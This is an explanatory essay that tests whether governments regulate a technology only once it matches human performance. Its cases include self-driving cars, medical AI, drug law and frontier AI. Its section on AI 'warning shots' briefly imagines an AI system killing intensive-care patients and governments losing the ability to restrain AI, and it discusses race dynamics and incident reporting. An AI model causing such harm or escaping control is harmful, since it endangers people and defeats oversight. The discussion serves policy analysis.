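# Do Regulators Wait Until a Technology Matches Human Performance?

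## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Governments control new technologies in ways that range from publishing advice to banning products, and scholars of regulation have long asked what determines when they act. One answer, especially relevant to machines that take over human work, is that governments begin serious rulemaking only once a technology visibly performs as well as people do. Four fields can help test this claim: self-driving cars, with rules from before and after the cars matched human drivers; drones, which went from a ban by default to rules for flight beyond the operator's sight; medical AI, where approval requires proof of performance; and frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time), for which lawmakers wrote rules from 2021 to 2025.

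### Three claims in one

The sentence as written is too vague to be proved wrong, because "serious", "visibly" and "as well as people" can each be interpreted to fit a case that would otherwise count against it. It also combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false.

The necessity claim is that a technology does not face binding rules before it reaches parity with humans. Parity means performing as well as a stated group of humans on a stated task, by a stated measure. A binding rule is a law, regulation or permit condition that an authority can enforce, unlike guidance or a voluntary pledge. If the claim is that this always holds, one binding rule from before parity disproves it. If the claim is that it usually holds, testing it requires counting cases across fields.

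The sufficiency claim is that rules follow once someone has shown that a technology matches human performance. Technologies that match people and stay unregulated count against it. Testing the claim requires a time limit, because a missing rule can always come later, and the limit has to allow for how slowly governments write rules.

The causal claim is that regulators write rules because a technology has reached parity. It can be false even if the other two claims are true. Suppose a technology becomes good enough to sell widely at about the time it becomes as good as people. Wide sales lead to accidents, and the accidents lead regulators to write rules. The rules would then appear at about the time of parity, but parity would not have caused them.

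*A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an introduction from the US Office of the Federal Register, lists factors that may lead an agency to start a rule. They include new technologies and new data, which could cover evidence of parity, as well as accidents, petitions, lawsuits, presidential directives and recommendations from Congress. With each final rule, a US agency must publish the problem it is addressing and the data it relied on, so an agency that acted because of parity would normally cite the evidence for it. These statements are an imperfect record of motive, since agencies write them with the courts in mind and may give the reason that will survive a lawsuit rather than the one that moved the officials.

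### Why parity has no single date

To say when self-driving cars reached parity with humans, one must first choose which drivers to compare them with. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, put forward three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety standard for such cars, treats "careful and competent" as a higher bar than "average" because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

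The date when automated vehicles match human performance depends on which human driver they are compared with. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The UK government takes this as a sign that current vehicles are safer than the average driver, but notes that the figures come from one operator in another country. Nobody can date parity with the careful and competent driver in the same way, because there is no agreement on what that driver does. Members of the public describe such a person by behavior, such as anticipating hazards and keeping to suitable speeds, and not by crash rates. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners.

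The same problem is worse for general-purpose AI, which has no single task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same tasks, then reporting what share of the people each system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten of the proposal's cognitive faculties matches at least half the sample on each, while one at the 99th percentile matches almost everyone. A headline could call both systems "human-level", though they might arrive years apart.

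Most comparisons are cruder. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people AI is compared with are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students. Its examples also show how much the result depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70% and leading models scored 85–88%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 94% for that later pair of Anthropic models and adds that Anthropic considers the test saturated. But an exam is a single task and a job involves many, and in a 2025 evaluation of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the best systems reached only 50–70% of human performance.

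Performance on a test may not carry over to ordinary use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study with 1,298 participants, gave people ten medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely condition and decide what to do. Language models working alone identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and newer ones may serve lay users better. Still, a regulator who took the 94.9% figure as proof of parity would have misjudged how well the models worked for lay users. Burnell and colleagues argue more generally that tests of ability cannot replace evaluation in the setting where people will use the system.

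A technology's average performance can also differ widely from its performance in a particular place. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places. The cars' crash rate was 68% lower overall, but the difference ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars crashed 4% more often than people did. Fifty million miles is also too few to show much about deaths, the rarest and worst outcome. Road deaths in the United States run at a little over one per hundred million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers could easily cover that distance without killing anyone.

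Parity therefore has a range of dates, each specific to a group, a task and a measure. The claim is about what governments can see, so the relevant date is when the evidence became public, even if the technology reached parity earlier.

A rule can also require a technology to match human performance, which is different from lawmakers waiting for it to do so before they act. Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to frame their principles so that authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Parliament can impose this condition before any car has met it.

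### How a rule gets made

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and gives agencies the power to fill in the details. An agency that wants information early may publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comment before the agency has a draft. The agency must then, with some exceptions, publish its proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so that the public can respond. According to the Office of the Federal Register, the comment period is usually 30 to 60 days, but can be 180 days or more for complex rules. The agency then revises its plan, drops it or publishes a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for more important rules.

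The White House reviews significant rules twice, before the agency proposes them and again before it makes them final. A review is usually limited to 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP). In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual survey of federal rules, Crews (2026), a critic of regulation, finds that a review typically takes about two and a half months. Agencies that the president does not directly control were exempt from these reviews until an executive order of February 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Noteworthy federal agency rules*.

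Together, these periods should add up to about a year, but many rules take far longer, and much of the delay comes before the public sees a draft. A flow chart from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, shows 12 to 36 months for the preliminary work alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, published an advance notice on electric cars in 1991 but did not propose a standard until 1998, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022). Agencies can move faster if they show good cause, such as an urgent threat to public safety. They may then issue an interim final rule that is binding immediately and take comments afterward.

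The European Union makes most of its laws by a different procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member governments, can each amend it, and it becomes law when both agree on the same wording. They often settle their differences in informal meetings with the Commission, called trilogues. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of laws pass at the end of the first reading or the start of the second. However, the first reading has no time limit.

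Large EU laws often apply in phases after they are adopted. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first bans applied after six months and its duties for general-purpose models after a year, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028. These dates can also change. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due in August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to delay them until December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's stated reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies and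 inspectors would need, and it did not cite how well the AI systems performed.

Rulemaking can take years, so the date of a final rule doesn't show when regulators began to respond. A final rule issued two years after parity may have begun as an advance notice three years before parity. A year without public action after parity is not evidence against the sufficiency claim if the preliminary work alone can take three years. An open rulemaking therefore counts as a response, and several years without one count against the claim.

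### Five steps of engagement

"Serious" needs a scale. This one runs from the lightest involvement to the most exacting:

1. Study. Officials gather facts and commit themselves to nothing. The two Law Commissions spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles before Parliament acted.
2. Guidance or pledge. An authority publishes advice, or companies make promises that nobody can enforce. Most frontier AI companies have agreed voluntarily to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before launch, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.
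3. Reporting duty. Firms may carry on, but must tell the authority what happens. US rules oblige companies to report crashes that involve automated driving.
4. Binding rule on who may operate and how. The bans in the EU's AI Act belong here. They forbid certain uses however well the system works.
5. Performance standard. This is a binding rule that fixes how well a system must perform and how to test it. In the description by NHTSA (2020), US vehicle standards set a minimum threshold of performance, and they come with test conditions and procedures.

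Serious rulemaking starts at step four. A reporting duty is also enforceable, but it has its own entry because it requires disclosure without restricting anything else. Governments don't have to take the steps in order and can start with a ban.

Reporting duties also make it harder to tell whether evidence of parity prompts regulation or results from it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the insurance institute's Waymo figures, took its data on driverless crashes from reports that federal rules require. Some of the best public evidence of parity therefore exists because a regulator had already stepped in.

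Steps four and five can be hard to tell apart. Britain's Act of 2024 sets a level of safety, but in June 2026 the government was still consulting on the principles for judging it and had not yet consulted on the details of authorization. A required level of safety is not a performance standard until there is a settled test for it, so the Act is at step four for now.

The claim looks most natural at step five. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that regulators can write a traditional safety standard only for a technology that is fairly mature, with consistent and measurable performance. But maturity is different from matching human performance. The Center's own example, whether a battery leaks in a crash, has no human benchmark. A mature machine with measurable performance can still be worse than people, and a machine that is already better than people may still be changing every month.

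### Prior approval and self-certification

The timing of a first rule also depends on what the law allows before the rule exists. Under prior approval, the law forbids a product or activity until an authority permits it. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes the US version for the highest-risk medical devices, including those that sustain life. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence of safety and effectiveness before a company may sell one. Under self-certification, a firm declares its own compliance and the authority acts afterward. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from a European road safety group, notes that authorities in the EU must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, while US manufacturers certify their own. The US regulator, NHTSA, issues no approvals but has run a compliance testing program since 1968.

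These defaults can produce a misleading result in either direction. Where prior approval is the default, enforceable law exists before the invention does, so the necessity claim seems to fail however the technology performs. Under self-certification, a new kind of car can go on sale with no rule for its novel parts, and any rule comes late enough to look like a response to the car's success. The first binding rule therefore means the first one made for the technology itself, and any older law that already covered it is recorded separately as the legal default.

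### What goes on record for each case

Every case gets the same four entries:

- The date of the first binding rule, at step four or above. The date is that of adoption, with the opening of the process and the start of application alongside where they fall far apart.
- The date of the first performance standard, or a note that none exists.
- The date or dates of parity, each with its human group, task and measure, counted from when the evidence became public.
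- The event just before each step, whether an accident, a new statute, a company's request, a court case or a published comparison with people.

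## The argument that regulators wait until a technology performs

No well-known writer defends exactly the claim that governments wait until a technology matches human performance. The closest claims come from American vehicle regulation, and they are that officials wait until a technology is mature, meaning that it works reliably and they can measure how well.

The clearest statement of this argument is in NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a notice asking the public how the agency should regulate self-driving systems. NHTSA says that when it has required carmakers to install a technology, in most instances it "has not done so until the technology is fully developed and mature". For self-driving systems, it preferred guidance for the time being and reserved mandatory requirements for later. In 2022, the GW Regulatory Studies Center told readers not to expect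 traditional safety standards for self-driving cars while the technology was changing so fast. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes similar language about AI in general from the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage".

NHTSA's example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Engineers began developing it for cars in the late 1980s, and by 1995 three manufacturers had fitted it to some of their models. NHTSA encouraged other manufacturers to adopt it by adding rollover tests to its consumer ratings in 2001 and 2003. It then studied real-world crashes, found that the system prevented them, and proposed to make it mandatory. By then, 29% of model-year 2006 vehicles sold in the United States already had it.

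Stability control helps drivers but does not replace them, so the question of whether it matched human performance never came up. Self-driving cars do replace the driver, so the obvious way to judge them is to compare them with one. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2014), a briefing paper from the American research institute RAND, advised policymakers to avoid premature regulation and also to compare the cars with average human drivers. In *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, Fraade-Blanar and a colleague argue that the cars will win public trust only if they are at least as safe as people expect ordinary cars to be. Together, these views suggest that officials should not set a standard until the technology is mature, and that it is not mature until it drives as well as people do, which is close to the claim that regulators wait for a technology to match human performance.

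### What a performance standard needs

US law requires vehicle standards to be objective and practicable. A federal appeals court held in 1972 that "objective" means repeatable measurements can show whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA therefore has to decide which aspect of performance matters, devise a test that gives the same result each time, and choose a pass mark. For brakes, it can measure stopping distance. A self-driving system has to sense its surroundings, interpret them, plan a route and follow it, and NHTSA doubted that any obstacle course could cover enough situations to test all of that. Systems also differ in where they can operate, so a fair test for one may be meaningless for another. The agency also normally buys cars anonymously to test them, which it cannot do with robotaxis that aren't for sale.

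Much of the technical work on standards happens outside government. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that opposes early rules for self-driving cars, points out that federal policy since 1995 has told agencies to adopt standards from private bodies where they can, instead of writing their own. A regulator following this policy has nothing to adopt until those bodies finish their standards.

NHTSA also had a bad experience with regulating early. In the 1970s it required trucks and buses with air brakes to stop without locking their wheels, and in far shorter distances than large trucks of the time could manage. In practice, manufacturers had to fit antilock computers to each axle. The devices were unreliable, with reported failure rates well over 50%, and some trucks lost their brakes entirely. In 1978 another appeals court struck down requirements in the standard and told the agency to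 make reasonably sure that its rules do not make the roads more dangerous. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for waiting, but the rule failed because it depended on equipment that did not yet work. A rule that only kept unproven brakes off the road would have avoided the problem.

### How much data is enough

*Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), a RAND analysis, found that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and under some scenarios hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety clearly, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Detecting differences in more common outcomes takes fewer miles, which is why Waymo's record could show a difference in serious injuries before it could show one in deaths.

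Software updates make the counting harder. If analysts start again after every update, the miles never accumulate, and if they never start again, the total describes software that no longer runs. Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a RAND study that Uber paid for, propose a moving average:

Aₙ = W × Dₙ + (1 − W) × Aₙ₋₁

Here Dₙ is the safety measure for the latest period, such as crashes per million miles, Aₙ₋₁ is the average up to the period before, and W is the weight on the latest figure. With monthly periods and W at 0.6, the latest month counts for 60% of the result, the month before for 24% and the one before that for 9.6%. A higher W makes the average reflect the current software more closely but bases it on fewer miles. Once someone has decided how much old behavior should count, a regulator can get a usable number from a technology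 that keeps changing, which weakens the idea that the technology must stop changing first.

The longest wait anyone has suggested comes from people RAND interviewed, who thought self-driving cars might have to make up "perhaps 20 to 30 percent" of the fleet before there was enough data for the analysis that regulation requires. The Reason Foundation quotes this from a footnote in a RAND report it does not name. The report is probably the 2020 study that Safe Home Alabama's *Safe Enough* summarizes under the same title. Uber also requested that study, and RAND consulted industry, government observers and safety researchers for it. The figure is a guess by unnamed interviewees, not a RAND calculation.

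Taken literally, the interviewees' threshold of a fifth of the fleet would mean tens of millions of self-driving cars on American roads before the first standard. NHTSA acted much sooner on stability control. The 29% in that case was a share of new vehicles sold. The share of all cars on the road was lower, because most were older and came from years when fewer buyers got the system. The threshold also has little to do with matching human performance. Self-driving cars could reach a fifth of the fleet while driving worse than people, or drive better than people with only a few thousand on the road.

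### Costs, courts and blame

Agencies also have to justify the cost of a rule. In 2020, Department of Transportation regulations barred its agencies from issuing a rule unless they expected the benefits to exceed the costs, except where the law or a compelling safety need required it. Estimating the benefit of a minimum standard for self-driving systems requires knowing how often systems crash when they meet it and when they do not. Nobody has those figures before companies deploy the systems. NHTSA asked the public how it could tell whether a rule was "actually needed versus theoretically desirable", and how it could validate a standard when no vehicles were widely available to test.

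The law does not require NHTSA to wait, however. The 1972 decision that defined "objective" also held that the agency may require improvements to existing technology or the development of new technology. Waiting is partly NHTSA's own policy, which it described when explaining why it had no standard for self-driving systems.

The political part of the argument is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Legislators have little time, so they attend to products their voters can see, such as robotaxis on the street, sooner than to prototypes on a test track. Yet the GW Center's 2022 commentary notes that members of Congress were already calling for swift rules on self-driving cars, when most test vehicles still carried safety drivers.

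Fear of blame should also lead officials to wait. If an official writes a strict rule for an immature technology and the technology then fails, its backers can blame the rule. If the official waits and the machine hurts someone, most of the blame falls on the company. NHTSA warned in its notice that early standards could divert developers' effort and deprive the public of safety benefits, though it did not give fear of blame as a reason for waiting. The same fear can also lead officials to regulate sooner, because an agency that must approve a product before sale shares the blame if that product causes harm. The effect of this fear therefore depends on existing law. Existing law and accidents are also rival explanations for the timing of rules.

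### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The best-known theory behind the argument comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which describes a dilemma. It begins as a problem of information, because early in a technology's life, when it would be cheap to change, nobody can predict its effects well enough to know what to change. It later becomes a problem of power, because by the time people can see the effects, the technology is part of everyday life and changing it has become slow and expensive.

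Before robotaxis carry passengers, for example, a city cannot know whether the main trouble will be crashes, blocked fire engines or emptier buses. Ten years later it may know, but by then residents have sold their cars, bus routes have closed and investors have paid for depots. The city could still impose a rule, but it would face far more opposition and cost than at the start.

The Collingridge dilemma describes a drawback to regulating early and another to regulating late, but it does not predict that regulators will wait. The waiting argument adds that officials usually prefer the drawback of acting late, because under the procedures for making a standard they face more trouble for knowing too little than for delay. People who want early rules also rely on the dilemma. Eguiluz and colleagues use it to defend the EU's AI Act, arguing that regulators can act early if they build in ways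 to adapt, such as supervised trials. Collingridge recommended that societies choose flexible technologies that are cheap to correct and introduce them in small steps so that people could learn from mistakes, rather than wait to regulate.

The information Collingridge thought was missing concerns a technology's effects on society, not how well it performs compared with people. A machine's effects can be obvious when it performs far worse than a person, or take decades to appear even when it performs better. The theory therefore better explains why rules follow wide use than why they would come once a technology matches human performance.

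Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, used the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between emerging technologies and the law meant to govern them. He argued that technology is speeding up, while much of the law assumes that technology stands still, and legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower at adjusting. Larry Downes had made a similar point in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), contrasting exponential change in technology with incremental change in law.

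The pacing problem and the waiting argument both predict late rules, but only the waiting argument predicts that agencies start late, so the date an agency opens a rulemaking can help distinguish them.

### The electric-car standard

The US safety standard for electric cars shows the difference. NHTSA (2000) dates the opening notice to 27 December 1991 and published the final rule on 27 September 2000. The standard, which covers electrolyte spills and electric shocks, took effect on 1 December 2001, two months later than planned (NHTSA, 2001). The GW Center wrongly says that NHTSA issued it in 2010, nearly 20 years after the process began. In June 2010, NHTSA amended the existing standard to ease the introduction of fuel-cell vehicles. The agency replaced the standard in December 2024 with *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; FMVSS No. 305a Electric-Powered Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024).

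The corrected dates still leave almost nine years between the opening notice and the rule, so the case remains good evidence for the pacing problem. But it is poor evidence that regulators wait until a technology performs, because NHTSA opened the matter when hardly anyone drove an electric car, to find out which standards it would need for their safe introduction. Its 2020 notice lists electric vehicles among the technologies it regulated in anticipation. NHTSA also had a reason to hurry, since California was due to require that 10% of car companies' sales there be zero-emission vehicles, and a 1992 federal law required government fleets to buy alternative-fuel vehicles.

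NHTSA could also act early because it already knew the hazards of electric cars. Batteries can leak and high voltage can kill, and a laboratory can measure both dangers in a crashed car before anyone knows whether electric cars will sell. No comparable list of hazards existed for self-driving software in 2020.

### What the argument predicts at each step

How long an authority must wait depends on how much it needs to know before acting, and the amount it needs to know differs across the five steps of engagement.

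| Step | What the authority must know | When the argument expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Almost nothing | Any time |
| Guidance or pledge | Roughly what good practice looks like | Early |
| Reporting duty | Who the operators are and which events matter | Early, because reports supply the missing data |
| Binding rule on who may operate and how | What could go wrong and who should answer for it | Unclear: late if politics decides, early if only knowledge matters |
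| Performance standard | What to measure, how to test it and which pass mark is worth its cost | Late |

The claim is weakest at the fourth row, because serious rulemaking starts there. In February 2020, ten months before it called standards for self-driving systems premature, NHTSA gave Nuro an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 driverless delivery vehicles a year for two years. The vehicles carried no people and could not exceed 25 miles an hour. NHTSA attached conditions that last for the vehicles' whole useful life, including crash reports and cybersecurity requirements, and could end the exemption if Nuro broke them. The agency wrote those terms without needing a measure of how well the vehicles drove. California had also issued permits to 66 companies for tests with safety drivers by July 2020.

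A defender of the claim could answer that only performance standards are serious regulation and that permits and reports are preliminaries. That would make the claim almost true by definition, because nobody can say how well a machine must perform before working out how to measure its performance. The claim would also no longer explain much about the rules companies face in a technology's early years.

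The argument also conflates rules that require a technology with rules that restrict it. Requiring every new car to drive itself before the software matched human drivers would cause deaths, so it is sensible to wait for parity before imposing that kind of mandate. The case for restricting the software is strongest while it drives worse than people, and weakens as it improves. NHTSA's examples of waiting are mostly mandates. The standards it was considering for self-driving systems could apply only to cars that already have one, and it makes little sense to wait for parity before introducing a rule of that kind.

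## The argument that accidents, existing law and industry demand start rulemaking

Governments regulate many technologies that have no human performance to match, and some of these, such as oil tankers and medicines, face strict rules. Whatever led to those rules could also lead to rules for machines that take over human work. The main possible causes are accidents, existing law, requests from industry and competition between governments.

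### Accidents and policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how issues reach lawmakers. He described three streams that run through government largely independently. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the problem stream as the recognition that policymakers need to deal with something, and the policy stream as the development of proposals. The politics stream includes the public mood and changes of government. A new law becomes possible when all three meet, an opportunity Kingdon called a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work on his framework, say these windows are often brief.

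Because attention moves on quickly, a proposal has a much better chance if somebody wrote it before the policy window opened. Carp (2018) notes in the law review article *Autonomous Vehicles* that if lawmakers miss a window, years may pass before they can return to the same issue.

An accident can create an opportunity for new rules. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, sudden calamities that draw the attention of citizens and policymakers to a problem. He found that their effects vary. According to a summary by the bookseller Woodslane, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over spill cleanups, while the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had less concrete results. The oil was visible, but the effects of the nuclear accident were intangible and the politics of nuclear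 power were already polarized. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, adds that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue after such an event.

American drug law shows how an accident can determine when a rule is adopted. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against some infections. The company had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test the product for safety. A bill to strengthen the drug law had been before Congress since 1933, and in 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The drug's effectiveness played no part in the timing.

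Congress did not require proof that drugs work until 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects. The birth defects were a safety problem, which the 1938 law already covered. But Senator Estes Kefauver had a drug bill ready that dealt with effectiveness, and the scandal helped it pass. A disaster can therefore lead to a performance requirement that has little to do with the disaster. This fits Kingdon's account, in which problems and proposals develop separately.

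### Warning shots

In debates about AI, the accident theory appears as the idea of a "warning shot", a harmful but limited incident that alerts people to a much larger danger. On this view, governments will do little about advanced AI until one happens. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the head of one AI company expects no government action before "a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and considers that the best case. The remark is secondhand and Russell did not name the executive, but it suggests that some people in the industry accept the theory.

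Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, doubts that a disaster would start rulemaking by itself. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. She imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power outage and another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. She thinks a warning works only on people who already know what it would mean and what to do next. This conclusion would make her own campaigning necessary, so she has a stake in it, but it also fits Kingdon's point that a proposal has to exist before the policy window opens.

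A comment on her essay quotes the writer Gwern, who calls the idea of a warning shot "a viciously circular definition", because people apply the term only to events that convinced them. If that is right, the theory cannot be disproved. Testing it requires identifying the incidents before knowing which of them led to rules.

An incident may also push governments the wrong way. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon and AI companies then arguing that they must hurry to build better defenses. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 is a precedent, as it alarmed Americans and led Congress to spend more on science and education.

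*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race to build human-level AI to show why a warning might not slow the developers either. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the winner gains 100, the loser gains nothing, and there is a 10% chance, whoever wins, of a disaster in which each loses 200. Winning is then worth 80 on average and losing is worth −20, and this gap of 100 is the reason to race. If an incident persuades both sides that each would lose 400 in a disaster, the values fall to 60 and −40, but the gap is still 100.

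The gap between winning and losing can even grow. If a developer believes that the chance of disaster is 5% when it wins and 15% when its rival does, a warning that raises the loss from a disaster from 200 to 400 widens the gap from 120 to 140, which makes winning more urgent. But the model is mostly a reason to doubt that developers will restrain themselves voluntarily. It still allows for an incident severe enough to make governments impose liability, which would change the payoffs.

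Governments also need to hear about an incident before they can respond to it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on frontier models, mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Authorities may therefore never hear about near misses, which would warn them with the least harm. A warning could also come too late. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread to more countries and companies automate their research, even if everyone agrees by then that restraint is necessary.

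A cyber incident has drawn attention in the US Congress but has not so far led to a law. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes a bill introduced after the incident that would let the government shut down risky models. Two months later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was still elusive and that President Trump opposed regulation. Congress works slowly, so two months is too short to show that the theory has failed.

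### The law already in force

Where the law requires prior approval, a regulator deals with a technology from its first use, however poor it is, even if there has been no accident. In other cases, an agency can be unable to act on a technology, good or bad, because the legislature did not foresee it when it gave the agency its powers. Carp cites doubts among legal scholars about whether any US agency has authority over animals that carry genes from another species and are not meant to be eaten. The agency then needs a new statute, so the timing again depends on Kingdon's windows.

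The FDA treated two genetically modified fish differently mainly because they fell into different legal categories, although both fish did what their makers intended. In 2003 the agency declined to regulate the GloFish, a zebrafish that glows because it carries a gene from another species, on the grounds that aquarium fish are not food. A salmon modified to grow faster, which people would eat, spent about two decades in the FDA's approval process before the agency allowed it in 2015.

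Existing law also affects what a new rule is for. If the law forbids a technology by default, the first rule will probably loosen the ban, and officials have to be satisfied that the technology is good enough. Comparing it with people is an obvious way to judge that. If the law allows the technology by default, the first rule will probably restrict it, and officials need evidence that a product already on sale causes harm. The claim that regulators wait for parity with human performance should therefore be most accurate where prior approval is the default, even though regulators there get involved earliest.

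Legal defaults can explain why two countries treat the same machine differently. But because defaults can stay the same for decades, they can't explain why one of those countries changes its rules in a particular year.

### Requests from industry

Companies often oppose regulation, but they also have reasons to ask for it. If existing law blocks a company's product, the company needs a new rule before it can sell it. A company that sells nationwide may prefer one national rule, even a strict one, to many local ones. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Carp applies this idea to new technologies, arguing that established firms may use their influence to handicap a newcomer, while developers such as Google and Uber may try to stop safety rules that would cost them money.

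The US federal government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Leaders of the young aviation industry had pressed for the law because they thought flying would not succeed commercially until the public trusted it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) holds that governments have historically adapted to technology after a catastrophe, and cites the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. That collision, though, led Congress to reorganize a system of binding rules that was already 30 years old.

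Carmakers resisted federal regulation of car exhaust at first but came to accept it as a way to avoid a different standard in every state. California required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year, and other states were considering limits of their own. In 1967 Congress barred every state except California from setting its own limits.

Industry also influences rules it did not request. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state committees on AI, finds that industry voices carried disproportionate weight and that the committees hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. The discussions also began after AI was in wide use, which fits the point about the Collingridge dilemma that rules tend to follow a technology's spread.

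Industry requests alone are not enough to produce a rule, however. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that the heads of AI companies were asking for regulation and that neither Trump nor Congress was hurrying to provide it. Industry demand probably works best when the companies agree on what they want and the government loses little by granting it. For example, companies can more easily obtain a permission that costs the treasury nothing than a new agency.

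### Competition between governments

Governments also react to one another. Some write rules to attract an industry, because companies want to know that what they do is legal. Others write rules to restrain an industry that has settled in a neighboring jurisdiction. American states responded to cryptocurrency in both ways. New York introduced a demanding license for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, and several companies left the state. Wyoming passed laws in 2018 and 2019 to attract cryptocurrency companies.

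Strict rules can also spread. When a large market sets a strict rule, companies that must meet it there have less reason to oppose it elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's car standards. Competition therefore doesn't always weaken regulation.

State laws on self-driving cars have differed widely. According to Carp, by 2018 ten states, including Texas, Arizona and Florida, expressly allowed fully autonomous vehicles on their roads, while Connecticut, New York and Massachusetts allowed only tests with a licensed driver ready to take control. Tennessee, Colorado, North Carolina and Texas prohibited their cities from banning the vehicles. The technology was the same in every state, so its performance cannot explain the differences. The permissive states plausibly wanted to attract companies, though the text of a law rarely proves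 a motive.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation has to predict something that the parity claim does not, or the record cannot separate them.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the parity claim does not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | A rule follows a disaster even if the technology is far worse than people | Rules with no notable event before them, or repeated disasters with a proposal ready and no rule |
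| Existing law | Equally capable technologies get rules at different times because the law classifies them differently | Countries with opposite defaults writing their first rules at the same time |
| Industry demand | A rule follows a request and removes an obstacle or a cost for the companies that made it | Rules that the industry fought, or years of united requests without a response |
| Competition | A government acts soon after a rival does, and sooner if it has an industry to win or lose | Governments acting at unrelated times, or all at once after the same event, whatever they stood to gain |

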